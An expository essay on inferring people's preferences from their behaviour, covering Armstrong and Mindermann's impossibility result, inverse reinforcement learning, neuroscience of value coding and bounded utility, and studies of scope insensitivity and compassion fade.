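*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that an observer who knew everything a person had ever done, and exactly what she would do in every possible situation, still could not work out from this alone what she wants.

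They model a person as two parts. The reward function R represents her preferences by giving a value to each action in each situation. The decision procedure p turns those values into her behaviour π, including any mistakes, so p(R) = π. The observer sees only π and has to infer both p and R. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some procedure that produces that behaviour from that reward function.

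If an official always picks the health programme that saves more lives, one explanation is that she wants to save lives and chooses the option she values most. Another is that she wants people to die but chooses the option she values least.

| Programmes on offer | Her choice | Values if she wants to save lives | Values if she wants people to die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save 10 or 100 lives | 100 | 10 or **100** | −10 or **−100** |
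| Save 0 or 5 lives | 5 | 0 or **5** | 0 or **−5** |
| Save 999 or 1,000 lives | 1,000 | 999 or **1,000** | −999 or **−1,000** |

The bold number is the value of the programme she chooses. It is always the higher one in the third column and the lower one in the fourth. Both explanations fit every row and would fit a million more, because reversing every preference and also the procedure that turns preferences into choices leaves the choices unchanged. The behaviour also fits an official who has no preferences and follows a rulebook.

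Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably identify the official's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Reversing both the preferences and the procedure adds only a few instructions, so the explanation that she wants people to die is almost as simple as the explanation that she wants to save them. The rulebook explanation is also among the simplest, since it needs little more than a description of her behaviour.

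Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic explanation of human behaviour would be much more complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A realistic explanation would have to specify how strong this effect is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this claim about complexity as a conjecture, with informal arguments, but they prove the result about opposite preferences, assuming that the programming language can express the reversal briefly.

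### Which assumptions would be enough?

Almost nobody would take the official for a failed murderer, because we assume that people are at least moderately good at getting what they want. The usual formal version of this assumption is noisy rationality, in which people choose better options more often but not always. It rules out the interpretation that the official always picks the worst option.

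Noisy rationality also lets an observer measure how strong a preference is. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a standard formula:

log(π(a|s) / π(a′|s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′).

Here π(a|s) is the probability that someone takes action *a* in situation *s*, and Q is the total value she expects from it, now and later. If she picks tea 73% of the time and coffee 27% of the time, Q is about 1 higher for tea than for coffee. Only the difference has meaning, as with any utility function. To work out why she values tea more, the observer must also assume something about her beliefs and patience.

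The method goes wrong if people make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose a man buys cigarettes every morning and says every evening that he wants to quit. Under noisy rationality, each purchase is further evidence that he prefers to smoke. But if he is addicted, the purchases may be repeated failures to do what he wants. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how far behaviour can depart from several standard models before an observer draws the wrong conclusions about preferences. The method can therefore work with an imperfect model of people's mistakes, depending on the size and kind of the model's errors.

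Researchers can also study mistakes in cases where they already know people's preferences. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning the link between preferences and behaviour from such cases. If researchers pay people to win a game, they can reasonably assume that the players want to win, and treat bad moves as errors. They can then look for similar errors elsewhere, such as in medical decisions, but they have to assume that people make the same kinds of mistakes there as they do in games.

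An observer might also change the person's situation to see how she reacts. According to *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a biased person in one environment can look exactly like an unbiased person in an environment where the rewards have a different scale. The observer may be able to tell them apart by changing the environment, but not by watching alone. Such experiments can distinguish between a few plausible explanations, but they can't rule out every conceivable one, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even for an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation.

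If we ask the official what she wants, her answer is also behaviour that we have to interpret. If she wants people to die, she might be as bad at stating her preferences as she is at pursuing them. To learn from her answer, we must assume that people usually try to tell the truth about what they want and often succeed. Morris and colleagues needed a similar assumption to estimate weights from choices. They assumed that someone who kept choosing homes away from traffic disliked traffic.

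These assumptions seem so natural that people rarely notice making them. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions, and point out that humans must share many of them, because we often agree about what other people want and when they are being irrational. Sharing them gives a human brain an advantage in modelling another human, although the same habit of assuming similarity can mislead surrogates.

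The remaining difficulty is that people sometimes disagree about what counts as a mistake. Suppose someone would pay no more to save ten thousand lives than to save one thousand. She may place little value on the additional lives, or she may value them but fail to grasp the difference between the numbers. We cannot tell which from her payment alone, and the two explanations imply very different utility functions.

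### Is a utility function a useful model of a person?

Critics think utility functions leave out too much of how people decide. In *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, Sotala quotes the philosopher Tim van Gelder's complaint that utility theories don't explain where utilities come from, why they change or how people deliberate. Sotala prefers a model that can explain some of this, in which people pay more attention to an action's consequences as the time to act approaches, and their attention to possible harms rises more steeply than their attention to rewards. Someone might therefore eagerly book a parachute jump months ahead, then refuse to jump on the day. A utility function with one fixed value for jumping cannot explain both choices.

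A defender could give jumping a different value at every moment, but this makes the model too flexible. It could then reproduce any behaviour by giving a value of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. Armstrong and Mindermann use this function as one of their degenerate explanations. Nobody could use it to predict a choice they didn't already know.

Defenders therefore need simple utility functions that predict new choices. Besides shoppers' response to higher prices, readers who replied to Sotala cited the prediction that rent caps will cause housing shortages. Others objected that the same kind of reasoning predicts that minimum wages will cause unemployment, and they thought the evidence for that was weak. Sotala agreed that utility functions can sometimes be useful, as long as people remember that they are simplifications.

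*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* defends them on similar grounds, arguing that a model should capture robust patterns but doesn't have to get every detail right. Many supposed counterexamples also disappear once the function includes everything the person cares about, such as fairness or regret. People also don't have to calculate expected utilities to maximise them. A musician who stopped to calculate the value of each possible next note would ruin the performance, so habit may serve her goals better.

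Other failures are harder to explain this way. Someone goes to the shop for soap and forgets to buy it. Someone else could win £100 by naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. She is able to say the words "181 and 457", but she doesn't. It would be absurd to conclude that the first person didn't want soap or that the second didn't want £100.

Armstrong and Mindermann's distinction between preferences and procedure helps settle much of this dispute. A utility function represents only the preferences, so predicting what a person will do also requires a model of her habits, attention and mistakes. Someone choosing for her needs the preferences without the mistakes. A husband who knows that his wife panics in hospitals should use this to predict what she would say there, but not to decide which treatment she would want.

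## Must a finite brain have a bounded utility function?

The linear model is simple enough to fit easily in a human brain, but some people think the brain's physical limits prevent it from describing anyone's preferences.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Against discount rates*, argued that people shouldn't care less about a benefit only because it comes later. He pointed out that a discount of 5% a year would make saving one person from torture today worth the torture of 168 people a century later. In the comments, a reader called Peter said he thought an artificial intelligence would need some kind of bounded utility function. Yudkowsky replied that nobody whose own utility function is unbounded should build a machine with a bounded one. Another reader asked why he assumed that any human's function was unbounded, and readers argued about this at length.

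### Does a limit on neurons limit utility?

One reader argued that utility must be bounded because the brain represents how much someone wants or fears an outcome through the firing rates of neurons and the levels of chemicals such as dopamine and endorphins, all of which have a maximum. The reader also pointed out that pain may seem proportional to the number of lashes at first, but stops rising in proportion if the lashes go on long enough.

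Nobody disputed that the brain's signals have a maximum, but people who replied rejected the assumption that a signal's strength is the same thing as utility, or at least rises and falls with it. Someone whose horror has reached its limit might feel equally horrified by the torture of a million people and the torture of a billion, yet choose the million without hesitation. Since a utility function only summarises what she would choose, it has to give the two outcomes different numbers.

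The defender of the bound answered that some mechanism in her finite brain still makes the choice. This is true, but the mechanism could take many forms, and some of them use a limited signal to track an unlimited quantity. One reader suggested that dopamine might rise for a while when a person's situation improves, then return to its usual level. Suppose every improvement worth one unit of utility causes the same brief rise. After a thousand improvements, she is a thousand units better off, but her dopamine has never risen further than it did after the first. Similarly, a man who grows rich may feel no happier than before and still refuse to give the money back.

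The example shows that a bounded signal doesn't logically imply bounded utility. It doesn't show that brains work this way.

### What do dopamine neurons respond to?

Dopamine neurons respond to changes. According to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* (2010), they fire more after a reward that is better than the animal predicted and less after one that is worse, but a fully predicted reward has no effect on them. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (2024) describes this brief response as the fastest and strongest change in dopamine. A monkey that expects juice still wants it, so the size of the response can't measure how much the juice is worth to the monkey.

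Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, compared the dopamine response with utility functions measured from choices. They offered two monkeys gambles for juice and found the certain amount each monkey liked as much as the gamble. On one day, for example, an even chance of 0.1 or 1.2 millilitres was worth the same as 0.76 millilitres for certain, so the utility of 0.76 millilitres was halfway between the utilities of the other two amounts. They then divided the range into smaller steps in the same way. For both monkeys, utility rose slowly for small amounts, faster for medium amounts and slowly again for large ones.

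Stauffer and colleagues then recorded 83 dopamine neurons while the monkeys received juice without having to choose. In each of three gambles, the better outcome was 0.15 millilitres more than the average. The neurons responded about twice as strongly to this surprise when the amounts were medium, where utility rose fastest. Their response therefore followed marginal utility, the extra utility from a little more juice, rather than total utility.

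Marginal utility can stay small while total utility grows without limit. If a brain followed the linear model and signalled each life saved separately, it would not need a stronger signal for the trillionth life than for the first.

In the saturating model, by contrast, the marginal amount shrinks towards zero. The monkeys' utility functions flattened as the amount of juice approached 1.2 millilitres, but this is only about a quarter of a teaspoon, and it is weak evidence about how people value lives. A curve can also keep flattening without being bounded, as the logarithm does, and eventually exceed any given number.

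### How do other neurons represent large values?

The brain also has to compare options before it receives anything. Many researchers think that it does so partly in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, where some neurons fire faster when an animal sees a more valuable offer. In 2009, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa reported that these neurons adjust to the range of values on offer, an effect known as range adaptation. In a later presentation, Padoa-Schioppa (2010) summarised it with a formula:

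firing rate = c₀ + Δ × V / ΔV.

Here V is the value of the offer, ΔV is the range of values available at the time, c₀ is the neuron's baseline rate and Δ is the amount by which its rate can vary. Across 937 recorded responses, Δ did not differ detectably between sessions with a value range of two units and sessions with a range of ten.

Suppose a neuron can add up to 20 spikes per second to its baseline. If offers range from 0 to 2 in value, an offer worth 1 adds 10 spikes. If they range from 0 to 10, the same offer adds only 2 spikes, and 10 spikes now represent a value of 5. The neuron's maximum is the same in both cases, but the value that produces it is five times as high in the second.

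Range adaptation would cause strange choices if the brain simply compared firing rates. Suppose a monkey is offered up to two drops of apple juice and up to five drops of water. One drop of juice or two and a half drops of water would make the neurons for that drink fire at half their range, so the monkey would be willing to swap one drop of juice for two and a half of water. If the experimenter then offered up to ten drops of water, the monkey would demand five for the same drop of juice.

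Rustichini, Conen and colleagues (2017) tested this prediction in *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, using 220 sessions in which monkeys chose between two juices. Partway through each session, they doubled or halved the range of one juice. If the monkeys' brains had compared uncorrected firing rates, the rate at which the monkeys traded one juice for the other should have changed by a factor of about two. It hardly changed, with an average ratio of 1.006. Some later stage of the circuit must therefore correct for the range. Rustichini and colleagues suggest that the connections from these neurons to the next ones strengthen or weaken to compensate.

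This result is a serious problem for the argument from saturating neurons. To know how much a monkey values an offer, we need both the firing rate and the correction applied to it. A maximum firing rate therefore limits how much the monkey can value an offer only if the correction is also limited.

A limited firing rate does restrict precision. If 20 spikes cover a range of two drops, each spike represents a tenth of a drop. If the same 20 spikes covered a range of 8 billion lives, each would represent 400 million lives, and random variation in firing would hide any smaller difference. Rustichini and colleagues found the same effect on a small scale in monkeys, which lost more value to bad choices when the range was wider. Someone who relied on such signals would find it hard to feel the difference between two large disasters, but she would be misjudging their size, which doesn't necessarily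 limit how much she cared.

*BOLD Subjective Value Signals Exhibit Robust Range Adaptation* provides some evidence for range adaptation in people. In its experiment, people chose between a fixed sum of money now and various sums later, while a scanner measured blood flow in their brains. In several regions, the results fitted the prediction that activity would rise less steeply with value when the later sums covered a wider range. *Is the whole the sum of its parts?* (2025) argues that people need some such adjustment because the same neurons have to help them choose a house and choose a main course.

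### Could neurons compare values by dividing them?

Kenway Louie and Paul Glimcher have studied another kind of adjustment, called divisive normalisation. As *Multiple timescales of normalized value coding underlie adaptive choice behavior* (2018) explains, the activity of each neuron is divided by a common factor, which usually includes the activity of its neighbours. For a choice between A and B, a simple version gives the firing rate for A as

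R(A) = M × V(A) / (σ + V(A) + V(B)),

where M is the maximum rate and σ is a constant. Let M be 100 and σ be 1. If A is worth 10 and B is worth 20, the rates are about 32 and 65. If both values are a trillion times as large, the rates are about 33 and 67. Neither can ever exceed 100, but B's rate is always exactly twice A's.

If A is the only option, the formula becomes M × V(A) / (σ + V(A)), which is the saturating model with σ in place of K. A researcher who recorded the neuron and treated its firing rate as utility would conclude that the animal had a bounded utility function. With two options, however, the researcher could tell from the same neurons' firing rates which was better, and by what ratio, at any scale.

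The formula has a limitation that supports the case for a bound. Some earlier part of the brain must supply V(A) and V(B) before they can be divided, and no neuron can fire fast enough to supply a value of a trillion trillion.

Researchers also disagree about how widely the brain uses division. *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex* (2018) reports division in one part of the orbitofrontal cortex, to a degree that depended on the choice context. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* (2023) found that division described people's learning poorly, and argues that range adaptation better fits most recordings from the brain's valuation areas. Some researchers doubt that the orbitofrontal cortex represents value at all. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) treats the view that it does as one of several theories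 scientists have held about the region.

Range adaptation and divisive normalisation are both forms of relative coding, in which a neuron's firing depends on how an option compares with others. Relative coding weakens the argument that preferences must be bounded because neurons saturate, since the same maximum firing rate can represent a few drops of juice in one setting and a house in another. But it is not evidence that preferences are unbounded. Rustichini and colleagues changed the range only by a factor of two, and nobody knows whether the correction they found would work over a factor of a billion.

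The correction also isn't always complete. *Multiple timescales of normalized value coding* found that monkeys' choices shifted with the rewards available in their recent environment. If people's choices shift this way too, no single utility function, bounded or unbounded, will describe them exactly.

### Can people have preferences about numbers they could never read?

A neuron can adapt to a range of rewards only if the animal learns what the range is, and nobody will ever experience 3^^^3 of anything. The defender of the bound made the related point that sufficiently large numbers can't enter a human brain within a lifetime. Reading out the digits of a tower of only four 3s, at ten digits per second and without sleeping, would take more than 11,000 years.

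The replies were that a person can have a preference about a number without reading it digit by digit. She can adopt the rule that, other things being equal, it is better for fewer people to be tortured. This one-sentence rule covers infinitely many cases. To apply it to a choice between 3^^^3 victims and 3^^^4, she only has to notice that 3 is less than 4. One reader observed that his brain, about 1,300 cubic centimetres in volume, could understand f(x) = 3x, which has no upper bound. Others pointed out that a few axioms describe all the whole numbers.

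The defender suggested that a 16-bit number would be enough to represent human utility. Such a number has 65,536 possible values, so if they were spread evenly over everyone alive, each would cover about 122,000 people. A better scheme would space the values by ratio, with 256 for each doubling of the number of people. It would cover populations of up to 2^256, or about 10^77, and distinguish any two that differed by more than about 0.3%. Few people's feelings about a disaster are that precise, so 16 bits may even overestimate how finely people feel such differences.

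A person with only these 65,536 values would still be indifferent between curing 1,000,000 people of cancer and curing 1,000,001, because both would get the same value. Most people would cure the extra person. They can make that choice by comparing the two numbers directly instead of comparing two feelings. A finite memory therefore limits someone's preferences less than it limits the values she can store.

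The defender also argued that if a person needed a machine to handle the numbers, the resulting preferences would no longer be those of a human being. But when someone uses a calculator to find out which of two mortgages is cheaper, the preference for the cheaper one is still her own.

A better objection to the rule about torture is that it only determines which of two outcomes is worse, while a utility function must also specify by how much. Someone can follow the rule without exception and still have a bounded utility function, such as the one in the saturating model.

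### Which choice could reveal a bound?

Another reader tried to avoid the problem of reading large numbers by introducing Omega, an all-knowing being. Omega will kill either *n* or 2*n* people, and lets you choose which. It tells you that *n* is a whole number too large to define within your lifetime. You would presumably still choose *n*.

The defender replied that a brain could make this choice with a few bits of utility, by treating more death as bad and less death as not so bad. The reply is right about this choice, but the linear and saturating models both assign higher utility to *n* deaths than to 2*n* for every *n*, so the choice can't distinguish between them.

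The reader who had introduced Omega recognised this and changed the offer to a gamble. You now choose between *n* deaths for certain and a gamble with a 99.999% chance of 2*n* deaths and a 0.001% chance that nobody dies.

In the linear model, the certain option has an expected harm of *s* × *n*, and the gamble has an expected harm of 0.99999 × *s* × 2*n*, or almost twice as much. The certain option is therefore always better under this model.

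In the saturating model, the gamble is better if

0.99999 × s × 2n × K / (2n + K) < s × n × K / (n + K).

Dividing both sides by *s* × *n* × *K* and rearranging gives

1.99998 × (n + K) < 2n + K,

which is true when *n* is greater than 49,999 × K. Beyond that point, *n* deaths are already so close to the worst possible harm that doubling them adds almost nothing, and even a 0.001% chance of saving everyone is worth more.

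If K is ten trillion (10^13), the switch happens at about 5 × 10^17 people, which is more than 60 million times the world's population. Even if K is one trillion, it happens at more than 6 million times the world's population.

The test is more practical with a higher chance that nobody dies. Under the linear model, the gamble is worth taking only if this chance is above 50%. Under the saturating model, the threshold is K / (2(n + K)), which is always lower. The table shows how much lower when K is ten trillion.

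| Certain deaths (n) | Linear model accepts above | Saturating model accepts above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50% | 49.999995% |
| 4 billion | 50% | 49.98% |
| 10 trillion | 50% | 25% |
| 10^15 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 5 × 10^17 | 50% | 0.001% |
| 3^^^3 | 50% | practically 0% |

The second row, a choice between the deaths of half the world's people and a gamble with everyone's lives, is close to the largest choice anyone could face today. The two models differ there by 0.02 percentage points. No survey could measure a person's switching point that precisely, because many people change their answers when asked the same question again, even about a few dollars. Most people would also care about human extinction for reasons other than the number of deaths, and the effect of those reasons on their answers would hide a difference this small.

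Even in theory, the gamble can show only that a utility function is unbounded, not that it is bounded. If someone would choose *n* certain deaths over the 99.999% gamble for every *n*, each doubling of the deaths must increase the harm by more than one part in 100,000. Repeated increases of that size eventually pass any limit, so her utility function is unbounded. But someone with an unbounded function could still accept the gamble for some *n*. For example, if each doubling of the deaths adds one unit of harm, the total harm is the base-2 logarithm of *n*, which has no upper limit. She would still accept the gamble once *n* passed 2^99,999, a number with about 30,000 digits.

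### Can anyone extrapolate from real choices?

The defender of the bound objected that nobody can extrapolate to infinity from a few samples near zero. Some other readers answered that they weren't extrapolating from samples, because proof by induction establishes a result for every whole number.

The proof that someone who always refuses the gamble has an unbounded utility function is valid, and it doesn't rely on samples. But it assumes that she would refuse for every *n*, which is a claim about infinitely many choices. If the evidence for this assumption is that she has refused a few gambles with small numbers, the defender's objection applies. If the evidence is that she sincerely accepts a rule against such gambles, it matters whether she would still follow the rule if *n* were 10^18 and the gamble offered the only chance that anyone would survive.

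The defender also claimed that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, favours bounded utilities that match the brain's known machinery. But the linear model is simpler than the saturating one, since it doesn't need K, and neuroscientists' findings on relative coding suggest that the known machinery could implement either model. The defender's best evidence was scope insensitivity, people's weak response to increases in the number of victims. This evidence concerns how people value lives, so it bears on the shape of their utility functions more directly than any limit on dopamine does.

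No record of a person's choices could show whether her utility function is bounded. She makes only finitely many choices in her life, and one of them involves the largest number of deaths she will ever consider. Any utility function that fits all of these choices would still fit them if it were changed beyond that number, either to level off or to grow without limit.

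## How do people value rising numbers of victims?

The best evidence for a bounded utility function was scope insensitivity, the finding that people's stated valuations rise much less than proportionally with the number of lives or animals at stake. If someone would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000, the saturating model seems to describe her better than the linear one. But her answers could also be similar for reasons unrelated to how much she cares about each bird.

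### What would people pay to save birds?

The best-known example comes from preparations for a lawsuit over the Exxon Valdez, a tanker that spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in 1989. Exxon expected officials to base their claim for damages on contingent valuation, a type of survey that asks people what they would pay for things nobody sells, such as the survival of wild birds, so it hired economists to test how accurate these surveys are.

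*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports a survey of 1,205 shoppers at two malls in Georgia. The shoppers stated in a questionnaire how much their household would pay for wire nets to keep waterfowl from dying in ponds of waste oil. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and another 200,000. Their average offers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups. If offers had risen in proportion to the number of birds, the average for 200,000 would have been $8,000.

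Individual offers varied so much that the survey could have missed a modest increase. The reported spread is compatible with a true difference of up to about $37 between the smallest and largest programmes, but not thousands of dollars. The economists also excluded 29% of the answers, including a few dozen very large offers and offers of $0 from people who objected to the question. They report that other ways of cleaning the data led to the same conclusions.

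Even someone with linear preferences might not make proportional offers. She might pay $100 to save ten swans from a gruesome death but not have the $1 million to save 100,000. She may also think that everyone should contribute to solving a large problem, and offer only her share. And saving more birds may not lead to more birds in the long run, because a few survivors can soon breed until they fill their niche, as a commenter on *Scope insensitivity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out. Limited money can't explain the median of $25, though, since most households could have paid more.

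In 1986, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued from a graph of what people would pay to clean up lakes in a Canadian province that such surveys are generally insensitive to scope, meaning that people offer about the same amount whether the benefit is large or small. Users of these surveys concede that some have this problem, but the economist Richard Carson disputed that it is general in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*. Two critics had claimed that, apart from work by Exxon and Kahneman, few studies had compared separate groups of people. Carson found more than 30, and in many of them people offered more money for a larger benefit.

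A survey passes such a test if it finds any statistically significant increase in what people offer. With enough respondents, a survey in which people offered $25 for 2,000 birds and $30 for 200,000 would pass. Passing therefore shows that people offer more for more birds, but not that they value each bird equally.

### Does a life count for less in a larger disaster?

*Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) suggested that people value saving a given number of lives less when more lives are at risk, much as a candle makes less difference in a bright room than in a dark one. The paper called this psychophysical numbing. In one experiment, 162 students considered sending a plane with water-purifying equipment to refugee camps in Zaire, where it would keep about 1,500 people alive. They chose to send it 93% of the time when the camp held 11,000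 refugees, but only 59% of the time when it held 250,000. These figures exclude the 17% of students who wrongly thought that the plane would save more people in a small camp.

In another experiment, researchers asked 54 students directly whether it was better to save 4,500 people in the small camp or 4,500 in the large one. About 44% chose the small camp, 14% chose the large one and 42% had no preference.

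The effect doesn't seem to come from worries that a little clean water would cause riots in a huge, desperate camp, or that the refugees would catch cholera again. Only one of the 54 students mentioned riots, and seven mentioned infection, some of them as a reason to help the large camp. The effect was also just as strong when the large camp already had 93% of the water it needed.

A utility function assigns numbers to whole outcomes, which here include the deaths in both camps. Saving 1,500 people in either camp leaves the same total number of dead, so any utility function that depends only on that total, bounded or unbounded, values the two rescues equally. The saturating model, in which each further death adds less harm, therefore can't explain the preference for the small camp when applied to total deaths, although the two look similar. A student who prefers the small camp must be treating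 each camp as a separate problem or caring about something besides the number of deaths.

In a third experiment, 165 students imagined running a charity with $10 million to give to one of three medical institutions. They stated the minimum number of deaths each institution's treatment would have to prevent to deserve the money. About 65% set higher minimums for diseases that killed more people. The students then ranked the three treatments, this time knowing how many deaths each would prevent.

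| Disease | Deaths last year | Median minimum, among students whose minimums rose | Deaths prevented in the ranking task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| B | 160,000 | 60,000 | 15,000 |
| C | 290,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 |

By the standards in the third column, only the treatment for disease A deserved the money. Yet more than 60% of all the students ranked C first, B second and A last, in order of lives saved. At least a quarter of the students must therefore have set rising minimums and then ranked the treatments as if only the number of lives mattered.

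Another 28% of the students set the same minimum for all three diseases. Their median minimum was 100 lives, far fewer than the other students demanded in return for the money.

### Do people help one victim more than many?

In some experiments, people give less when there are more victims, a pattern known as compassion fade. *Psychic Numbing and Genocide* (Slovic, 2006) describes people who would go to great lengths to rescue "the one" but become indifferent when that person is "one of many". *Helping one or helping many?* (Butts, Lunt and colleagues, 2019) combined 41 studies with 13,259 participants. On average, people were less willing to help larger groups and helped them less.

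Neither the linear nor the saturating model can produce this decline, because in both, more victims always means more harm. The decline would have to come from something else, such as the feeling that a donation is useless against such a large problem.

Most of these studies showed each person a single appeal, so someone asked to help eight children never learned that others were asked to help one. Meier (2023) points out in *Compassion for all* that Butts and colleagues deliberately left out studies in which people compared groups of different sizes. Meier describes several of those studies, most of which found no fade or the opposite. Garinther and colleagues (2022) found that people who saw several appeals, together or one after another, gave more to larger groups. In an experiment by Hsee and colleagues (2013), people who considered only one appeal offered about the same for 100 polar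 bears as for 200, while people who considered both offered twice as much for 200.

Meier also looked for compassion fade in more than 60,000 appeals on the fundraising site GoFundMe, where donors see many projects side by side. Among projects of the same type with similar descriptions, those whose main photograph showed more people raised no less money, and in some analyses they raised more. This is only indirect evidence about how donors respond to the number of victims, because a project to help a whole village may use a photograph of one child.

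These results leave three main explanations for answers that barely change as the number of victims rises. People may have bounded preferences, they may have linear preferences but misjudge large numbers, or they may be answering a different question from the one the researcher asked.

### Are people's preferences bounded?

A saturating model can reproduce offers that barely rise with the number of birds only if K is small. To fit the average offers of $80 for 2,000 birds and $88 for 200,000, K must be about 200 birds. A household with this utility function would pay no more than about $88 to save every bird on Earth. If K is one trillion, the saturating model predicts almost exactly the same hundredfold increase in value as the linear model. If the offers measured value directly, the survey would be equally strong evidence against the linear model and this version of the saturating model.

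The students' answers about diseases also fit small values of K, but no single value fits all of them. If each disease counts as a separate problem, the median minimums in the table imply a K of about 64,000 deaths for A and B, 86,000 for A and C, and 244,000 for B and C. For a student to rank C above B and B above A, K must be more than about 670,000.

Even a K of 244,000 would lead to extreme choices. Someone with this utility function would rather take a gamble with about a 0.003% chance that nobody dies, and otherwise the deaths of all eight billion people, than accept the certain deaths of four billion.

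The answers might also follow a curve that flattens but has no upper limit. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged the size of wars by their death tolls. The judged size rose roughly as the number of deaths to the power of 0.32, so a war with ten times as many deaths seemed only about twice as large. On this curve, every further tenfold increase in deaths about doubles the judged size again.

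A choice between *n* certain deaths and a gamble that risks 2*n* deaths could distinguish these possibilities. If *n* is 10 million, people who follow the linear model would still accept the gamble when the chance that nobody dies is above 50%. If harm instead grows as the 0.32 power of the number of deaths, this threshold is about 20% for every *n*. Under a saturating model with a K of 100,000, the threshold is 0.5% and keeps falling as *n* grows.

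Thresholds that fell steadily towards zero would be good evidence of bounded preferences. A survey could detect differences this large even if people answered inconsistently. None of the bird, camp or donation studies offered this choice. The nearest evidence comes from people comparing two numbers directly. Their valuations then usually rise more steeply with the number, the opposite of what we would expect if K were small.

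### Do people misperceive large numbers?

Someone with perfectly linear preferences would still give flat answers if large numbers seemed smaller to her than they are. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2020), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, explain how this could happen. They assume that the brain's quick, intuitive sense of a number *n* is

r = log(n) + ε,

where ε is random noise with the same standard deviation, ν, for every number. On a logarithmic scale, 10 and 20 are as far apart as 1,000 and 2,000, so people should confuse the two pairs equally often. This roughly matches how people judge the number of dots in a picture without counting them.

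An unusually high *r* is probably high partly because of noise. The best guess about *n* is therefore closer to the numbers the person usually encounters than *r* alone would suggest. If those numbers have a standard deviation of σ on the logarithmic scale, her average guess is

A × n^β, where β = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

and A is a constant. Since β is less than 1, her guesses rise more slowly than the true numbers.

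Suppose the noise is as large as the usual variation, so that β is 1/2. A disaster that kills 100,000 people then seems only ten times as large as one that kills 1,000, because the square root of 100 is 10. A donor who gives one dollar for each death she perceives will give only ten times as much to the larger disaster. An economist who saw only her donations would conclude that she cares less about each additional death.

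Khaw and colleagues tested the theory by asking 20 students to choose repeatedly between a sure sum of money and a 58% chance of a larger sum. As the theory predicts, the students' choices depended mainly on the ratio between the two sums, not on their size.

The noise in choices about money seems far too small to explain the bird survey. Khaw and colleagues found that σ = 0.26 and ν = 0.07 gave a good fit to one person's choices between gambles for a few cents in a 1951 experiment. These values make β about 0.93, so a hundredfold increase would feel like a 73-fold one. The survey's rise from $80 to $88 for a hundredfold increase would require a β of about 0.02, with the noise ν about seven times as large as the usual variation σ. Death tolls also vary much more than small prizes do, which should make σ larger and the distortion smaller.

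The distortion may depend on how people answer. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022) predict that it will be greater when people state a price for a gamble than when they choose between options. The bird survey asked for a price. But the theory doesn't apply to exact arithmetic or simple comparisons, such as choosing between $20 and $22. It therefore may not explain the answers of the students who compared refugee camps, since most of them knew that 4,500 lives were at stake in both.

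Misjudgement could still matter if the students thought about the number of people at risk before and after the rescue. A fall from 250,000 to 245,500 may feel much smaller than a fall from 11,000 to 6,500, though both are falls of 4,500. In an article for the British Academy, Christopher Olivola suggests a related explanation, that people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have heard of. Most fatal events kill only a few people, so a toll that rises from 5 to 50 passes many remembered tolls, while one that rises from 100,005 to 100,050 passes almost none. If so, people in countries that often suffer mass deaths will respond differently to a medium-sized disaster from people in countries that rarely do.

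If misperception is the main cause, people with a less precise sense of number should give flatter answers, and anything that makes a number easier to grasp should make answers steeper. Garcia and colleagues (2018) found part of this pattern with money, where people with a less precise sense of number avoided small risks more. The closest evidence for deaths is the experiment on wars, in which the exponent rose from 0.32 to 0.99, or almost linear, when people saw the same casualties as deaths per day instead of deaths per war. But the experiment doesn't show whether the new wording improved people's perception of the numbers or changed what they thought they were judging.

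The effect also depends on people's values, which perception can't easily explain. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* found the fade for environmental causes only among people who did not consider themselves environmentalists, and there is no obvious reason why environmentalists should have a better sense of number.

### Do people answer a different question?

A shopper who has never thought about waterfowl may have no idea what 20,000 of them are worth to her. She may instead ask herself what donation feels right for a good cause, and answer $25. That amount hardly depends on the number of birds, so a shopper who reads about 200,000 may well give the same answer.

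If this happens often, people's answers should follow whatever matters to the easier question, such as how good a donation would make them feel or how much of the problem it would solve. Butts and colleagues found that people expected to feel less good about helping a larger group and thought their help would achieve less. These two factors accounted for more of the decline in helping than people's concern for the victims did. According to the John Templeton Foundation's *The paradox of our collapsing compassion*, the psychologists Daniel Lim and David DeSteno found that compassion no longer faded when people believed their help would make a difference.

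The refugee experiment fits this explanation too. The plane met an extra 45% of the small camp's need for water but only 2% of the large camp's. A student who judged the plane by the share of the need it met would prefer the small camp, even if she valued every refugee's life equally.

People also change their answers when they see two appeals together, even though the numbers at stake stay the same. Most people agree that it is better to help more victims, but they can't easily tell whether 200 polar bears is a lot until they see another number. However, someone who offers twice as much for 200 bears as for 100 may value each bear equally, or she may have noticed that 200 is twice 100 and wanted to seem consistent. Answers that rise more steeply with the number of victims are therefore not necessarily closer to people's real preferences.

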